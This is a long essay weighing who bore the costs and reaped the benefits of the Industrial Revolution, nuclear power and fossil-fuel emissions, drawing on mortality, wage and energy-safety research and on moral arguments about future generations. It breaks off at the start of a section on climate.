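In a *Financial Times* column on why the Industrial Revolution still divides people, Sarah O'Connor (2026) argues that wage data are the wrong place to look for lessons. She recalls a scene from Charles Dickens's *Hard Times* in which a teacher asks a girl called Sissy whether a nation with fifty million in money is prosperous. Sissy answers that she can't tell unless she knows who has the money and whether any of it is hers. O'Connor also cites Thompson's point that some of the most bitter conflicts of the period were over health, working hours, child labour, security and independence, which no cost-of-living index measures.

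Women's work is the largest gap in the figures. *Family standards of living over the long run, England 1280-1850* (Weisdorf, Humphries and Horrell, 2021) found that a man's earnings alone rarely kept a family at a respectable standard, so wives and children had to earn as well. Many of them spun yarn by hand at home. O'Connor quotes the historian Benjamin Schneider's estimate that hand spinning employed nearly a sixth of women and children, or 8% of the whole population, and that machines destroyed this work in little more than fifty years.

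The mills created new jobs, but often in other places and for other people. Schneider's *A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology* uses evidence from a survey of the early 1830s to which 1,563 parishes replied. Women had little or irregular work in 34% of these parishes and none in 14%. If a wife lost all her earnings while her husband's stayed the same, an index of men's wages would not show the household's loss.

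Handloom weavers, by contrast, gained at first. Factory spinning made yarn cheap in the 1780s, and mill owners needed more weavers to turn it into cloth. As Allen describes in *The hand-loom weaver and the power loom*, their earnings rose until the power loom replaced them, and within about two generations their "golden age" had ended in poverty and unemployment.

Children had worked on farms and at spinning wheels long before there were factories. Industrialization changed the kind of work they did and, for many, the age at which they started. In Jane Humphries's study of more than 600 working-class autobiographies, boys in the first half of the nineteenth century typically started work at around ten. Horrell, Humphries and Voth (1998), in *Stature and relative deprivation*, report evidence that children without fathers made up a disproportionate share of child workers in mines and factories,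 started early and worked long hours. Parliament barred children under nine from most textile mills in 1833, and in 1842 it barred all women and girls, as well as boys under ten, from working underground in mines.

### Health in the industrial towns

Adult height is a rough measure of how well people lived as children, because hunger and repeated illness slow growth. In *Height, Health and History* (1990), Roderick Floud, Kenneth Wachter and Annabel Gregory compared the heights of military recruits and found that men born between about the 1830s and the 1850s were shorter than those born a little earlier, even though wages had begun to rise. John Komlos, working from similar records, thinks the decline started in the eighteenth century.

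But the army relied on volunteers, and when civilian jobs improve, taller and healthier men may take those jobs instead of enlisting. Recruits can then get shorter on average even if the population does not. Howard Bodenhorn, Timothy Guinnane and Thomas Mroz argued in 2017 that this could account for much of the apparent decline in height. Recruits' heights are therefore weaker evidence of hardship than they first appear.

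Death rates are better evidence, though historians dispute them too. Simon Szreter and Graham Mooney estimated that life expectancy at birth in towns of more than 100,000 people was only 29 or 30 years in the 1830s and 1840s, about ten years below the national average. Szreter blamed fast growth combined with political failure, since local taxpayers resisted spending on sanitation and housing.

*Urbanization and mortality in Britain, c. 1800–50* (Davenport 2020) challenges that account. Davenport points out that the estimate for the 1830s comes from Glasgow alone, and the one for the 1840s from Liverpool and Manchester. Deaths among children aged one to four did rise in the 1830s, but they rose in rural parishes as well, and they stayed high until about 1870. Scarlet fever became more dangerous and then less so over about the same period. Industrial towns were also less deadly than some older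 ones had been, such as London, where life expectancy in the early and middle eighteenth century was perhaps 18 to 22 years. Szreter and Mooney rejected her conclusions, and she answered them in *Nineteenth-century mortality trends*.

Her objection concerns the cause and timing of the deaths. The towns were still terrible places for small children, as a calculation from her tables shows. In Liverpool between 1838 and 1844, 236 of every 1,000 babies died before their first birthday, and 301 of every 1,000 who reached it died before their fifth. The proportion who died before the age of five was therefore

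1 − (0.764 × 0.699) ≈ 0.47.

In the 1890s the proportion of children who died young was still about 39% in central Liverpool, compared with about 17% in a group of rural Devon districts. Clerks in Liverpool missed some births, which makes the city's figure somewhat too high, but that error could not account for the gap.

National life expectancy rose between about 1760 and 1820, stalled until the 1870s, and has risen ever since. Davenport attributes a significant part of the early rise to smallpox inoculation and vaccination, so some of that gain came from a gamble other than industrialization. The stall came while workers were moving into large towns, and it ended well after wages had started to rise.

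Coal smoke caused some of the additional deaths. Nobody measured air pollution at the time, so *Coal Smoke and Mortality in an Early Industrial Economy* (Beach and Hanlon, 2018) estimates it from how many people worked in each local industry in 1851 and how much coal that industry burned per worker. Because polluted districts might have had high death rates for other reasons, such as poverty, Beach and Hanlon compared places just downwind of heavy coal users with similar places just upwind, and found more deaths downwind.

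By one estimate, industrial smoke explains about a third of the difference in death rates between town and country. The Economic History Society's *Effects of Coal-Based Air Pollution on Mortality Rates* (2018) reports that smoke shortened life expectancy by more than 5% in the worst places, such as Manchester and Sheffield. The smoke may also have reduced the economic gains. Hanlon's *Coal Smoke, City Growth, and the Costs of the Industrial Revolution* (2020) finds that heavier industrial coal use slowed cities' long-run growth.

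### Costs outside Britain

By the late 1850s, more than three-quarters of the cotton spun in British mills came from the United States, where most of the growers were enslaved. The enslaved population there rose from about 700,000 in 1790 to about 4 million in 1860. Slaveholders and traders moved roughly a million enslaved people to new lands in the South, many of them to grow cotton, and often broke up families to do it. When Parliament abolished slavery in most of the British Empire in 1833, it voted £20 million in compensation to the slaveholders and nothing to the people they had enslaved.

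Historians agree about the suffering slavery caused, but not about how much Britain's growth depended on slavery. In *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), Eric Williams argued that profits from slavery and the slave trade helped finance the Industrial Revolution. David Eltis and Stanley Engerman replied in 2000 that the slave trade and the sugar industry were too small a part of the British economy to have been decisive.

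Stephan Heblich, Stephen Redding and Hans-Joachim Voth revived Williams's case in 2022 by comparing different parts of Britain. By the 1830s, places with more slaveholding wealth had less farming and more cotton manufacturing nearby, and they estimate that Britain would have been substantially poorer without that wealth. Their study covers wealth from the British colonies, so it leaves out the benefit of cheap American cotton. American farmers grew more cotton in 1880 than in 1860, so the mills could get their supply without slavery. It is harder to say whether the crop would have grown so fast before 1860 if planters had needed to attract free workers.

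India's share of world industrial output fell from about 25% in 1750 to 2% in 1900, according to a 2008 paper by David Clingingsmith and Jeffrey Williamson. Indian textile makers lost their export markets and much of their market at home, so the fall was not only a result of other countries producing more. Britain had restricted imports of Indian cloth for much of the eighteenth century, and its own cloth later entered India at low duties.

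Clingingsmith and Williamson nevertheless trace part of the early decline to the break-up of the Mughal Empire, which damaged farming, raised the price of grain and so pushed up wages. Tirthankar Roy points out that many Indian handloom weavers survived by switching to cheap machine-made yarn. Hand spinners, as in England, had no similar way to adapt. Indian buyers got cheaper cloth, but India did not get factories, or the higher wages that eventually came with them, until much later.

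### How long did the gains take to arrive?

The eventual gains were enormous. One estimate, quoted in the online magazine UnHerd, is that world income per person took 6,000 years to double before 1750 and has doubled about every 50 years since. Britain's income per person is now more than ten times what it was in 1760. Life expectancy in England has risen from about 40 years in the mid-nineteenth century to about 81 today. Roughly a quarter of children in England and Wales died before age five around 1850, compared with about one in 200 today. Worldwide, more than four in ten children died that young in 1800, compared with fewer than one in twenty now.

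Medical discoveries, clean water and vaccines also saved a large share of these lives, and some countries reached low death rates while still fairly poor. But sewers and hospitals cost money, and industrial economies were much better able to pay for them.

A fair estimate is that urban working families in Britain waited three to four generations to become clearly better off, counting from 1760 and allowing thirty years to a generation. Wages had clearly risen after about two generations on the optimists' dates and about three on the pessimists'. If "better off" also means that more of a family's children survived, the wait in the large towns was nearly four generations, because deaths in early childhood did not fall in all of those towns until after 1870. The wait was much longer in India, where life expectancy was still below 30 in the 1920s.

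### Was it a gamble at all?

Industrialization seems unlike a gamble because nobody chose it as a whole. A mill owner who bought a spinning machine was deciding only whether it would be profitable. *What if they gave an Industrial Revolution and nobody came?*, an essay on the discussion site LessWrong, explains Allen's view that industrialization began in Britain because such machines were profitable there. Wages were high and coal was cheap, so a machine that burned coal to save labour was a good investment. Where labour was cheap, the same machine might lose money. Thousands of owners made this calculation for their own businesses, and none had to consider how all the machines together would affect the country.

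Even the best-informed observers did not foresee the rise in wages. Allen notes that Thomas Malthus, David Ricardo and Marx all expected real wages to stay flat under capitalism. Malthus and Ricardo thought that any rise in income would lead to more births, which would push wages back to subsistence. Marx thought that labour-saving machines would keep employers from having to bid wages up. All three described their own times fairly well but were badly wrong about the following century. Optimists can fairly cite this as a warning against gloomy forecasts, but it also means that nobody at the time can be credited with judging the odds correctly.

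Still, some of the decisions were deliberate and public. Parliament banned trade unions in 1799 and 1800 and kept the ban until 1824. The Luddites, textile workers who feared for their livelihoods, began smashing machines, and *Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth* (2025) dates their resistance to 1811–1816. Parliament responded by making machine-breaking punishable by death, and the government sent in troops. Ministers could see who was losing work and decided to protect the machines, though they could not have known how rich Britain would become.

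Industrialization is therefore best described as many private gambles and some public decisions about who would bear the losses. It was still a technological gamble, though people at the time did not collectively decide to take it.

### The optimist's reply

An optimist can accept nearly all of these harms and still ask what would have happened without industrialization. England had about 6 million people in 1760 and more than 21 million in 1871. Ashton argued in 1948 that a country of farmers and craftsmen could not have supported such growth. He pointed to Ireland, which had little industry but whose population had also grown fast, and where about a million people died in the famine of the 1840s. The comparison is imperfect because British policy made the famine worse, but there was a real danger of having more people than the land could feed.

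A similar defence in UnHerd compares England with its neighbours. In most of continental Europe, living standards fell as the population boomed, and real wages dropped to between a third and a half of the English level. Britain's output per person in 1840 was 50% higher than Africa's in the early 2000s. So it is fair to compare a Manchester mill worker with a poor labourer on crowded land, whose grandchildren would probably have been poor too. Without industrialization, later generations would have kept living short lives in poverty, though few of the people alive today would have been among them, a point the philosopher Derek Parfit made about railways.

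This is a strong reply to anyone who wishes industrialization had never happened, but a much weaker excuse for how it happened. A person today can be glad of the steam engine and still think that Parliament should have protected children sooner and that planters had no right to enslave anyone.

Optimists sometimes answer that the benefits could not be had without the harms. Allen's model partly supports this on wages, because in it the high profits paid for the investment. The argument is much weaker for the worst abuses. Parliament restricted child labour and abolished colonial slavery in 1833, and by Allen's figures output per worker grew almost twice as fast over the next few decades as it had in the previous three. This suggests that growth could survive the reforms, though it doesn't prove that they did no economic harm.

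### The six questions

Employers, investors and members of Parliament made most of the decisions. Even after the Reform Act of 1832, only about one man in five in England and Wales could vote, and no women could. Workers had some choice, since many moved to the towns for better pay, but their children and the enslaved people on American plantations had none.

People at the time understood some harms better than others. The loss of hand spinning was obvious in the villages where it happened. John Evelyn had complained in 1661 about the effects of London's coal smoke on health, so the mill owners of 1800 could have known that smoke was bad for people, although not how many it would kill. Economists did not estimate the deaths from industrial smoke until about 150 years later, and scientists took almost as long to establish that carbon dioxide from the same coal was warming the climate.

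The people who bore the burdens of industrialization and those who benefited from it overlapped much less than they did with inoculation. Mill owners gained within a few years, and so did anyone who bought cheap cloth. A weaver's family might lose its living in the 1820s and have well-paid great-grandchildren. That would be a real benefit to the family, but it would not compensate the weaver, and those who died young had no descendants to benefit.

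Later generations could stop some of the harm. Parliament shortened the working day and towns built sewers, but clean air came only in the second half of the twentieth century. Fukushima (2021) found in *The UK Clean Air Act, Black Smoke, and Infant Mortality* that the local smoke bans following the 1956 act eliminated the seasonal difference in infant deaths that came with burning more coal in the cold months. Industrialization as a whole was much harder to reverse. By 1871 England had more than three times as many people as in 1760 and could no longer have fed or employed them without its industries.

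## What did the builders of nuclear power leave behind?

By the 1950s the industrial countries depended on electricity, much of it from coal. Nuclear power offered electricity without smoke. A reactor splits atoms of uranium or plutonium, and the heat makes steam that drives a turbine. The used fuel remains dangerous for longer than any civilization has lasted. A Soviet reactor first supplied a grid in 1954, and Britain opened the first full-scale station two years later. *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power* (Makarin, Qian and Wang, 2024) reports 441 working reactors in 30 countries.

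Civil nuclear power grew out of weapons programmes, and governments can use reactors to make plutonium for bombs. But generating electricity and building weapons are different gambles. A reactor accident can ruin a region, while a nuclear war could kill a large part of humanity, and the superpowers came close to starting one by mistake more than once. Safety figures for nuclear electricity therefore leave out accidents at weapons plants, such as the one at Kyshtym in the Soviet Union, which killed about 200 people in 1957.

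### Deaths per unit of electricity

The usual way to compare the safety of energy sources is to count deaths per terawatt-hour, about as much electricity as 150,000 people in the European Union use in a year. The figures below come from Our World in Data's *What are the safest and cleanest sources of energy?* and include deaths from accidents and air pollution.

| Source | Deaths per terawatt-hour |
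|---|---|
| Coal | 24.6 |
| Oil | 18 |
| Gas | 3 |
| Hydropower | 1.3 |
| Wind | 0.04 |
| Nuclear | 0.03 |
| Solar | 0.02 |

The rates for coal, oil and gas come from a 2007 study of European power stations, which have good pollution controls. Newer research on air pollution suggests the worldwide rates could be four to nine times higher. The 1975 failure of China's Banqiao dam, which killed about 171,000 people, accounts for nearly all the hydropower deaths.

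For nuclear power, the calculation takes 433 deaths from Chernobyl and 2,314 from Fukushima and divides them by all the nuclear electricity that the world generated from 1965 to 2021:

(433 + 2,314) / 96,876 ≈ 0.03 deaths per terawatt-hour.

This comparison is slightly unfair to coal. Nobody can identify which individuals died from coal smoke, so researchers estimate the number from pollution's effect on death rates in large populations. The Chernobyl figure consists mostly of deaths from illnesses that doctors can link to the accident. Estimating radiation deaths the same way as smoke deaths would be fairer, and it produces much higher figures.

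### How many people did Chernobyl kill?

On 26 April 1986 a reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded and caught fire. Two workers died in the explosion, and 28 workers and firefighters died of radiation sickness in the following weeks. Our World in Data's *What was the death toll from Chernobyl and Fukushima?* also counts 19 people who survived radiation sickness but had died by 2006, some from causes such as tuberculosis and heart attacks. The rest of its total of 433 deaths is an allowance for thyroid cancer.

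Most of the thyroid cancer caused by the Chernobyl accident came from contaminated milk. Radioactive iodine fell on pasture, cows ate the grass, and children drank the milk because Soviet officials had not warned their parents. By 2015, doctors had found 19,233 thyroid cancers in the affected areas among people who were under 18 at the time of the accident. A United Nations (UN) scientific committee attributed about a quarter of these, or 4,808, to radiation. If 8% of those 4,808 patients eventually die of the disease, the toll is about 385, and if 2% do, it is about 96. Part of the increase in cases came from more thorough screening. *Thyroid Cancer after Chornobyl*, from the Max Planck Institute for Demographic Research, summarizes a recent study of every district in Ukraine, which also found that radiation only partly explains the differences between districts.

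The main disagreement is about the millions of people who received small doses. Many estimates use the "linear no-threshold" model, which assumes that cancer risk rises in proportion to the dose, however small. WHO's news release *Chernobyl* (2005) reports UN agencies' prediction of up to 4,000 eventual deaths among the roughly 600,000 people who were most exposed. About 150,000 of them would die of cancer anyway. An extra 4,000 deaths would raise that number by less than 3%, so death records can hardly confirm the prediction or rule it out.

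An article on openDemocracy called the release's headline claim untrue. The figure of 4,000 leaves out everyone who received a lower dose, and estimates that cover the rest of Europe are much larger. PRI (2011) reported that the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, put the number of cancer deaths at 27,000. Other estimates run from 16,000 to 60,000. The UN committee thinks such figures are too high, because it has found no persuasive evidence of other health effects in the general population.

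The table below repeats the nuclear calculation with different tolls for Chernobyl and keeps everything else the same.

| Assumed deaths from Chernobyl | Nuclear deaths per terawatt-hour | Coal is deadlier by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 433 | 0.03 | 870 |
| 4,000 | 0.07 | 380 |
| 27,000 | 0.30 | 80 |
| 60,000 | 0.64 | 38 |

Even by the highest estimate, nuclear power is far safer than coal and about four times safer than gas. It would be clearly more dangerous than wind or solar by that estimate, but these supplied almost no electricity when engineers built most of today's reactors.

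Deaths are only part of the damage. Chernobyl forced about 350,000 people to leave their homes, and the UN agencies considered its effect on mental health the largest public health problem it caused. Belarus, where most of the fallout landed, spent 22% of its national budget on dealing with the consequences in 1991.

### Fukushima

The accident at Fukushima in March 2011 followed the most powerful earthquake in Japan's recorded history and a tsunami. Nobody died of radiation sickness. The Japanese government attributes one later death, from lung cancer, to radiation and another 2,313 deaths to the evacuation, in which more than 160,000 people left the area. Some patients lost their hospital or nursing-home care, and many families spent months in crowded gyms and schools. The earthquake and tsunami caused some of the same hardship, so the number of deaths due to the evacuation is uncertain.

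Officials at Fukushima could not know in the first days how much radiation would escape, so an early evacuation was a reasonable precaution. But some of the later deaths came from keeping people away from their homes and doctors for so long. The authorities probably did too much, unlike those at Chernobyl, who at first did too little.

### The deaths that nuclear power prevented

Power stations that burn coal would probably have generated most of this electricity if nobody had built reactors. In 2013 the climate scientists Kharecha and Hansen, in *Prevented Mortality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions from Historical and Projected Nuclear Power*, estimated how many people the additional smoke would have killed. They assumed that coal would have replaced about 95% of the world's nuclear electricity and gas the other 5%. With their death rates for coal, gas and nuclear power, each terawatt-hour of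 nuclear electricity prevented

(0.95 × 28.67) + (0.05 × 2.82) − 0.07 ≈ 27.3 deaths.

The world generated about 66,000 terawatt-hours of nuclear electricity between 1971 and 2009. Kharecha and Hansen estimated, country by country, that using nuclear power instead of coal and gas prevented 1.84 million deaths, while nuclear power caused about 4,900. Their death rates for coal and gas could be wrong by a factor of four in either direction, so the true number of deaths prevented could be below half a million or above seven million.

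Benjamin Sovacool and other energy researchers criticized the estimate, partly for treating fossil fuels as the alternative to nuclear power. In their *Response to comment* (2013), Kharecha and Hansen denied presuming that nuclear power was the only major option. Coal is a sensible assumption for the past, because efficient gas plants that could run around the clock arrived only in the early 1990s, after most reactors were running. Some countries might have used less electricity instead, which would reduce the number of deaths prevented. But even a quarter of 1.84 million is far more than the highest estimate of deaths from Chernobyl.

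### What remains dangerous, and for how long?

Used fuel is most dangerous when it leaves the reactor. For the first few centuries, most of the radiation comes from the fragments of split atoms, mainly caesium-137 and strontium-90. Each loses half its radioactivity in about 30 years. After 600 years, the amount has halved about twenty times, and roughly a millionth of it remains.

Plutonium's main form takes about 24,000 years to lose half its radioactivity, so about 6% is still there after 100,000 years. Plutonium is little danger to someone outside a sealed container, but inhaling its dust can cause cancer. Engineers therefore plan to isolate used fuel for about 100,000 years, roughly twenty times as long as people have had writing.

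Most countries still keep their used fuel in pools or steel and concrete casks, which need guards and maintenance. Finland is the first to license a permanent alternative. On 22 October 2026 its government allowed the company Posiva to operate Onkalo, a set of tunnels in the bedrock of Olkiluoto island. Posiva will seal the fuel in iron-and-copper canisters and place them 400 to 450 metres underground, according to Xinhua's *Finnish regulator backs operating license for world's 1st spent nuclear fuel repository* (2026). It will then pack them in clay. If the copper fails, the clay and rock should still slow the waste's movement.

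The licence covers 6,500 tonnes of uranium in about 3,300 canisters, according to World Nuclear News' *Posiva given go-ahead to operate Finnish used fuel repository* (2026). Posiva must pass a final inspection before it buries any waste and has set no starting date. It expects the work to continue into the 2120s and then plans to close the tunnels, after which the Finnish state will be responsible for the waste. Finland's first commercial reactor started in 1977, so Finns will finish the work about 150 years after their ancestors began using the electricity.

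Other countries are further behind. Joule Post's *Finland Licensed the World's First Deep Geological Repository in October 2026* (2026) reports that Sweden started building a repository at Forsmark in January 2025, while the United States has about 95,000 tonnes of used fuel and no permanent site for it.

Chernobyl shows why it is risky to rely on later generations to guard waste on the surface. In November 2016 engineers slid a steel arch with a design life of 100 years over the ruined reactor. In February 2025, during the war in Ukraine, a drone tore a hole in it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) concluded that the arch could no longer contain radioactive material as intended, according to *Chernobyl Drone Attacks Gamble With Safety of Millions, UNDP Warns* (Sadler, 2026).

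### The parcel on the bus

The Australian philosophers Richard and Val Routley made the best-known moral argument against leaving such waste behind. In *Nuclear Energy and Obligations to the Future* (1978), they imagine a crowded bus on a long journey. At an early stop, someone sends a parcel of poisonous, explosive gas to a distant destination. The thin container may not last the whole way, and will certainly break if the road is rough or a passenger tampers with it. The sender knows this, but says the parcel may not leak and his business depends on sending it.

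Most people would think the sender had no right to do this. He keeps the profit, while the passengers bear the risk and get nothing for it. The Routleys thought that people who use nuclear electricity and leave the waste to their descendants do the same thing. In their view, distance in time makes no moral difference, just as the sender would not be excused if the passengers at risk boarded the bus after he had gone home.

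The builders of nuclear power left later generations cleaner air, power stations, scientific knowledge and the wealth that cheap electricity helped create. Many people also have parents or grandparents who would otherwise have died from coal smoke. Kharecha and Hansen estimate that nuclear power had prevented emissions equivalent to 64 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide by 2009. Some of that gas would have stayed in the air for thousands of years, so even distant generations benefit.

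This weakens the comparison but does not fully answer it. Only benefits that depended on nuclear power count, and a person living 50,000 years from now may gain very little from a power station that closed in 2020. Providing a benefit also doesn't automatically give someone the right to impose a risk. Even if the sender had left a little money on each seat, the passengers could still complain that he hadn't asked their permission.

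The alternatives matter more. If the sender's only other choice was a parcel that leaked fumes throughout the journey, sending the gas might be better for the passengers too. In the 1970s, the practical alternative in many countries was coal, which harms people immediately and leaves carbon dioxide for their descendants. The Routleys could answer that rich countries should have used less energy. That would have been better for future people, but there is little reason to think voters would have accepted it on a large enough scale.

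Waste disposal has also improved since 1978. The Routleys wrote when nobody had shown that permanent disposal would work, and they were right to object to producing waste in the mere hope of a solution. Onkalo is much more secure than the thin container in their comparison. Finnish rules require that for the first several thousand years the most exposed people receive no more than 0.1 millisieverts a year from it, a small fraction of the natural background dose. A leak would most likely slightly raise the cancer risk of people nearby, rather than kill many of them. The Routleys' argument remains strong against countries that have produced waste for decades without building anywhere to put it.

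Policy on this scale also affects who is born, a complication that Derek Parfit later explored in a case about buried nuclear waste.

### A debate in the open

People argued about all this while governments were still deciding how many reactors to build. In Britain, the physicist Brian Flowers chaired a royal commission that reported in 1976. Flowers did not oppose the industry and was a part-time member of the United Kingdom Atomic Energy Authority. Yet the commission recommended against any large nuclear programme until someone had shown, beyond reasonable doubt, that long-lived waste could be contained safely and indefinitely.

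The House of Lords debated the report that December. Lord Sherfield, a former head of the Atomic Energy Authority, praised the industry's safety record and argued that delay had dangers too. According to Hansard, Parliament's official record, he called waste a largely technological problem "about which most scientists and engineers are confident and many laymen are not". Another peer, Lord Strathcona, saw reactors as a stopgap for about fifty years, until nuclear fusion could take over, but those fifty years have passed and no fusion plant supplies a grid.

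In a 1977 Commons debate, a speaker asked whether an economy that ran on plutonium was compatible with democracy (Hansard, 1977). The discussion also reached the industry's own publications. The IAEA printed the World Council of Churches' *Public Acceptance of Nuclear Power*, a paper on the ethical issues.

Some voters decided on nuclear power directly. In November 1976, six western American states voted by more than two to one against proposals to restrict it. Two years later, Austria held a referendum on whether to start a finished nuclear power station at Zwentendorf. Ashby (1979) reports in *The Search for an Environmental Ethic* that 64% of the electorate voted and a narrow majority opposed starting it. The margin was about one percentage point. Chancellor Bruno Kreisky had hinted that he would resign if he lost, so some people may have been voting against him rather than the reactor.

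Austria's nuclear plant at Zwentendorf never opened because voters rejected it in a 1978 referendum. Austria banned nuclear power and later built a station nearby at Dürnrohr that burned coal until 2019. In sparing their descendants the risks of nuclear power, the voters exposed them to those of coal, probably without seeing the vote as a choice between the two.

The people who built reactors in democracies faced open criticism in a public debate, which counts in their favour. Waste was one of the main topics. Soviet citizens had no such debate, and future people had no vote anywhere, although Flowers and the Routleys tried to speak for them.

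### The cost of refusing

Germany offers the best evidence of what happens when a country gives up working reactors. After Fukushima, the government closed eight of its 17 reactors almost immediately and ordered the rest to close by 2022. The last three shut in April 2023 after a short extension.

*The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2022) estimates that the phase-out cost society €3–8 billion a year, mostly from deaths due to air pollution, compared with how the electricity system would have worked if the reactors had kept running. A 2019 working paper version found that coal and imported electricity replaced most of the lost output. It put the cost higher, at $12 billion a year, and is the source of the widely quoted figure of 1,100 extra deaths a year, which appears in World Nuclear News' *US study estimates costs of German nuclear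 phase-out*.

Could the danger of an accident justify that price? Suppose one would cost €500 billion, more than twice Japan's official estimate for Fukushima. To be worth €3–8 billion a year, the closures would have to remove a yearly accident risk of between

3 / 500 = 0.6% and 8 / 500 = 1.6%.

The world has had two accidents of the highest severity in about 20,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). At that rate, the ten reactors that Germany closed by 2017 would have had a combined risk of about 0.1% a year. Two accidents are too few for a precise estimate, but the real risk would have to be six to sixteen times as high for the closures to break even. Closing the reactors also did nothing about the waste they had already produced.

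Germany could have avoided much of the harm by closing its coal plants before its reactors. It was building wind and solar power rapidly in those years, and the new supply could have replaced coal instead of nuclear power.

Caution may have done even more harm in countries that stopped building reactors. Makarin and colleagues estimate that the worldwide slowdown after Chernobyl led to the loss of 318 million years of life through air pollution. Reason's *Nuclear Energy Prevents Air Pollution and Saves Lives* quotes their estimate that the world has 389 fewer nuclear plants as a result. The economists warn against taking the 318 million literally, and they could not quantify the accidents that the missing plants might have had. They also blame Chernobyl for a slowdown that had other causes. American utilities had stopped ordering reactors by the end of the 1970s, largely because of rising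 costs, and Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power* disputes that the accident was decisive.

Even so, refusing a technology can be a gamble with other people's lives. Neither the people who died from German coal smoke nor the Fukushima evacuees had agreed to the risks they faced.

### Opinion has moved

Support for nuclear power is much weaker than support for vaccination, but it has grown. Gallup found in 2025 that 61% of Americans favoured nuclear energy, up from 44% in 2016. In a Pew Research Center survey the same year, 59% wanted more nuclear plants, up from 43% in 2020. In Japan, a 2023 *Asahi Shimbun* poll found, for the first time since Fukushima, that a majority supported restarting idle reactors.

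When Germany closed its last reactors in 2023, 59% of people in a poll for the broadcaster ARD thought the decision was wrong and 34% thought it was right. Adults under 35 were the only age group in which more people supported the closure than opposed it. Younger Germans had benefited from the electricity for less time than older ones and will live with the waste for longer, though the poll can't show whether that was their reason.

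Like the vaccine polls, these surveys measured views about the present, not about whether earlier people were right to build reactors. Those views also change with current events. Support rose in several countries after Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 pushed up the price of gas. The higher price made working reactors more valuable, but it did not change what the builders of the 1970s had known or risked.

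### The six questions

Governments and electricity companies made nearly all the decisions, though voters occasionally had a say. Their knowledge of the risks varied widely. Waste was a familiar problem by 1976, and Western engineers had studied how reactors might fail. Soviet engineers knew that a Chernobyl-type reactor had partly melted near Leningrad in 1975, but secrecy kept the lessons from operators at other plants.

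The people who used the electricity also lived with most of the accident risk, except where fallout crossed a border. Many other people benefited without knowing it, because without nuclear power a coal plant near them would have been built or would have burned more coal. The longest burden falls on people who will have to look after waste from reactors that closed before they were born.

People learn of a nuclear accident within days, and the cancers it causes appear over decades. A waste repository could take thousands of years to leak, so none yet has a long enough record to show that it works. Engineers have to rely on tests of the materials and on the history of the rock.

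A country can close its reactors within a few years, as Germany did, but the used fuel remains dangerous. The country can still move the fuel somewhere safer, which is much easier than recovering the carbon dioxide that coal plants have released into the air.

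## Why are fossil-fuel emissions the hardest case for the optimist?

Coal, oil and gas still supply about four-fifths of the world's energy. People who burn them get heat, motion or electricity at once, but the carbon dioxide released warms the planet for thousands of years. Past generations and living people have therefore had most of the benefit of past emissions, while much of the harm is still to come and will fall mainly on people who had no part in the decision to burn the fuel.

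### Why the harm lasts so long

Carbon dioxide lets sunlight through but absorbs some of the heat that rises from the ground. If its concentration rises from C₀ to C, the extra heating, in watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, is about

5.35 × ln(C / C₀),

where ln is the natural logarithm. Each doubling adds the same 3.7 watts, so each additional tonne traps slightly less heat than the one before. But oceans and forests absorb a smaller share of emissions as the total grows, which leaves more of each tonne in the air. These effects roughly cancel, and warming is therefore close to proportional to all the carbon dioxide that people have ever emitted. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, puts it at about 0.45°C per trillion tonnes. People emitted about 2.4 trillion tonnes between 1850 and 2019, so the expected warming is

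0.45 × 2.4 ≈ 1.1°C,

which is about what thermometers show.

Because warming depends on total emissions over time, halving annual emissions only halves the speed of further warming. Temperatures stop rising when net emissions fall to about zero, and then stay roughly level for centuries. Stephen Gardiner's *A Perfect Moral Storm* (2006) quotes the climate scientist David Archer's estimates that 17–33% of fossil carbon will remain in the air after 1,000 years, 10–15% after 10,000 years and 7% after 100,000.

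A tonne of carbon dioxide produces most of its warming within about ten years, so the people who emit it feel some of the effect. Later people feel it too, on top of the warming from everyone else's emissions. Ice sheets respond slowly, and the sea will keep rising for centuries after the temperature levels off.

### What people knew, and when

In 1896, the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius made the first serious estimate of how much doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the Earth. His answer was 5 or 6°C, about twice today's best estimate. He was trying to explain the ice ages, and at the rate people then burned coal, a doubling would have taken thousands of years. He later wrote that a warmer climate would be pleasant.

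In 1938 Guy Callendar, a British steam engineer, collected records from weather stations around the world and found that the planet had already warmed. He attributed more than half of the rise to carbon dioxide. Most meteorologists doubted him. Callendar expected the warming to be good, with better harvests in the north and no return of the glaciers.

By 1965 scientists were more worried. President Lyndon Johnson's science advisers reported that carbon dioxide might rise by about 25% by 2000, enough to change the climate measurably and perhaps harmfully. The actual rise was about 15%. The advisers discussed spreading reflective particles over the oceans to cool the Earth, but they did not propose burning less fuel.

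The oil industry was also studying the question. Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, in *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023), found 16 temperature forecasts in company memos and scientific papers from 1977 to 2003. Exxon's own scientists had built or run the models behind 12 of them. Supran and his co-authors compared each forecast with the temperatures that followed, and counted it as accurate if the difference was within the statistical uncertainty. They repeated the test with an allowance for wrong assumptions about future carbon dioxide levels, so that a good climate model would not fail because of a bad guess about fuel use. Depending on the test, 63–83% of the forecasts were accurate. The forecasts averaged 0.20°C of warming per decade, about the same as those from university and government models.

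In public, Exxon stressed uncertainty and disparaged climate models. Two of the three researchers have given expert advice in lawsuits against oil companies, which is a reason to check how they chose the public statements. Their involvement matters less for the forecasts, which anyone can compare with the temperature record. Exxon knew about as much as academic and government scientists, who were publishing their results, so governments can't say the company kept the science from them, although its campaign made the science easier to doubt.

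The IPCC published its first assessment in 1990, and two years later governments agreed on a climate treaty, the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change. After that, no government could plausibly plead ignorance. In a 2025 opinion, which the United Nations has published, the International Court of Justice cites an IPCC estimate that 42% of all emissions since industrialization began came between 1990 and 2019. The world has since added roughly 40 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. By the end of 2025 the share emitted since 1990 was therefore about

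(1.0 + 0.24) / (2.4 + 0.24) ≈ 47%,

with all the amounts in trillions of tonnes. These figures include carbon dioxide from clearing forests, much of which people released early. For fossil fuels alone, the share since 1990 is more than half.

### Heat over a lifetime

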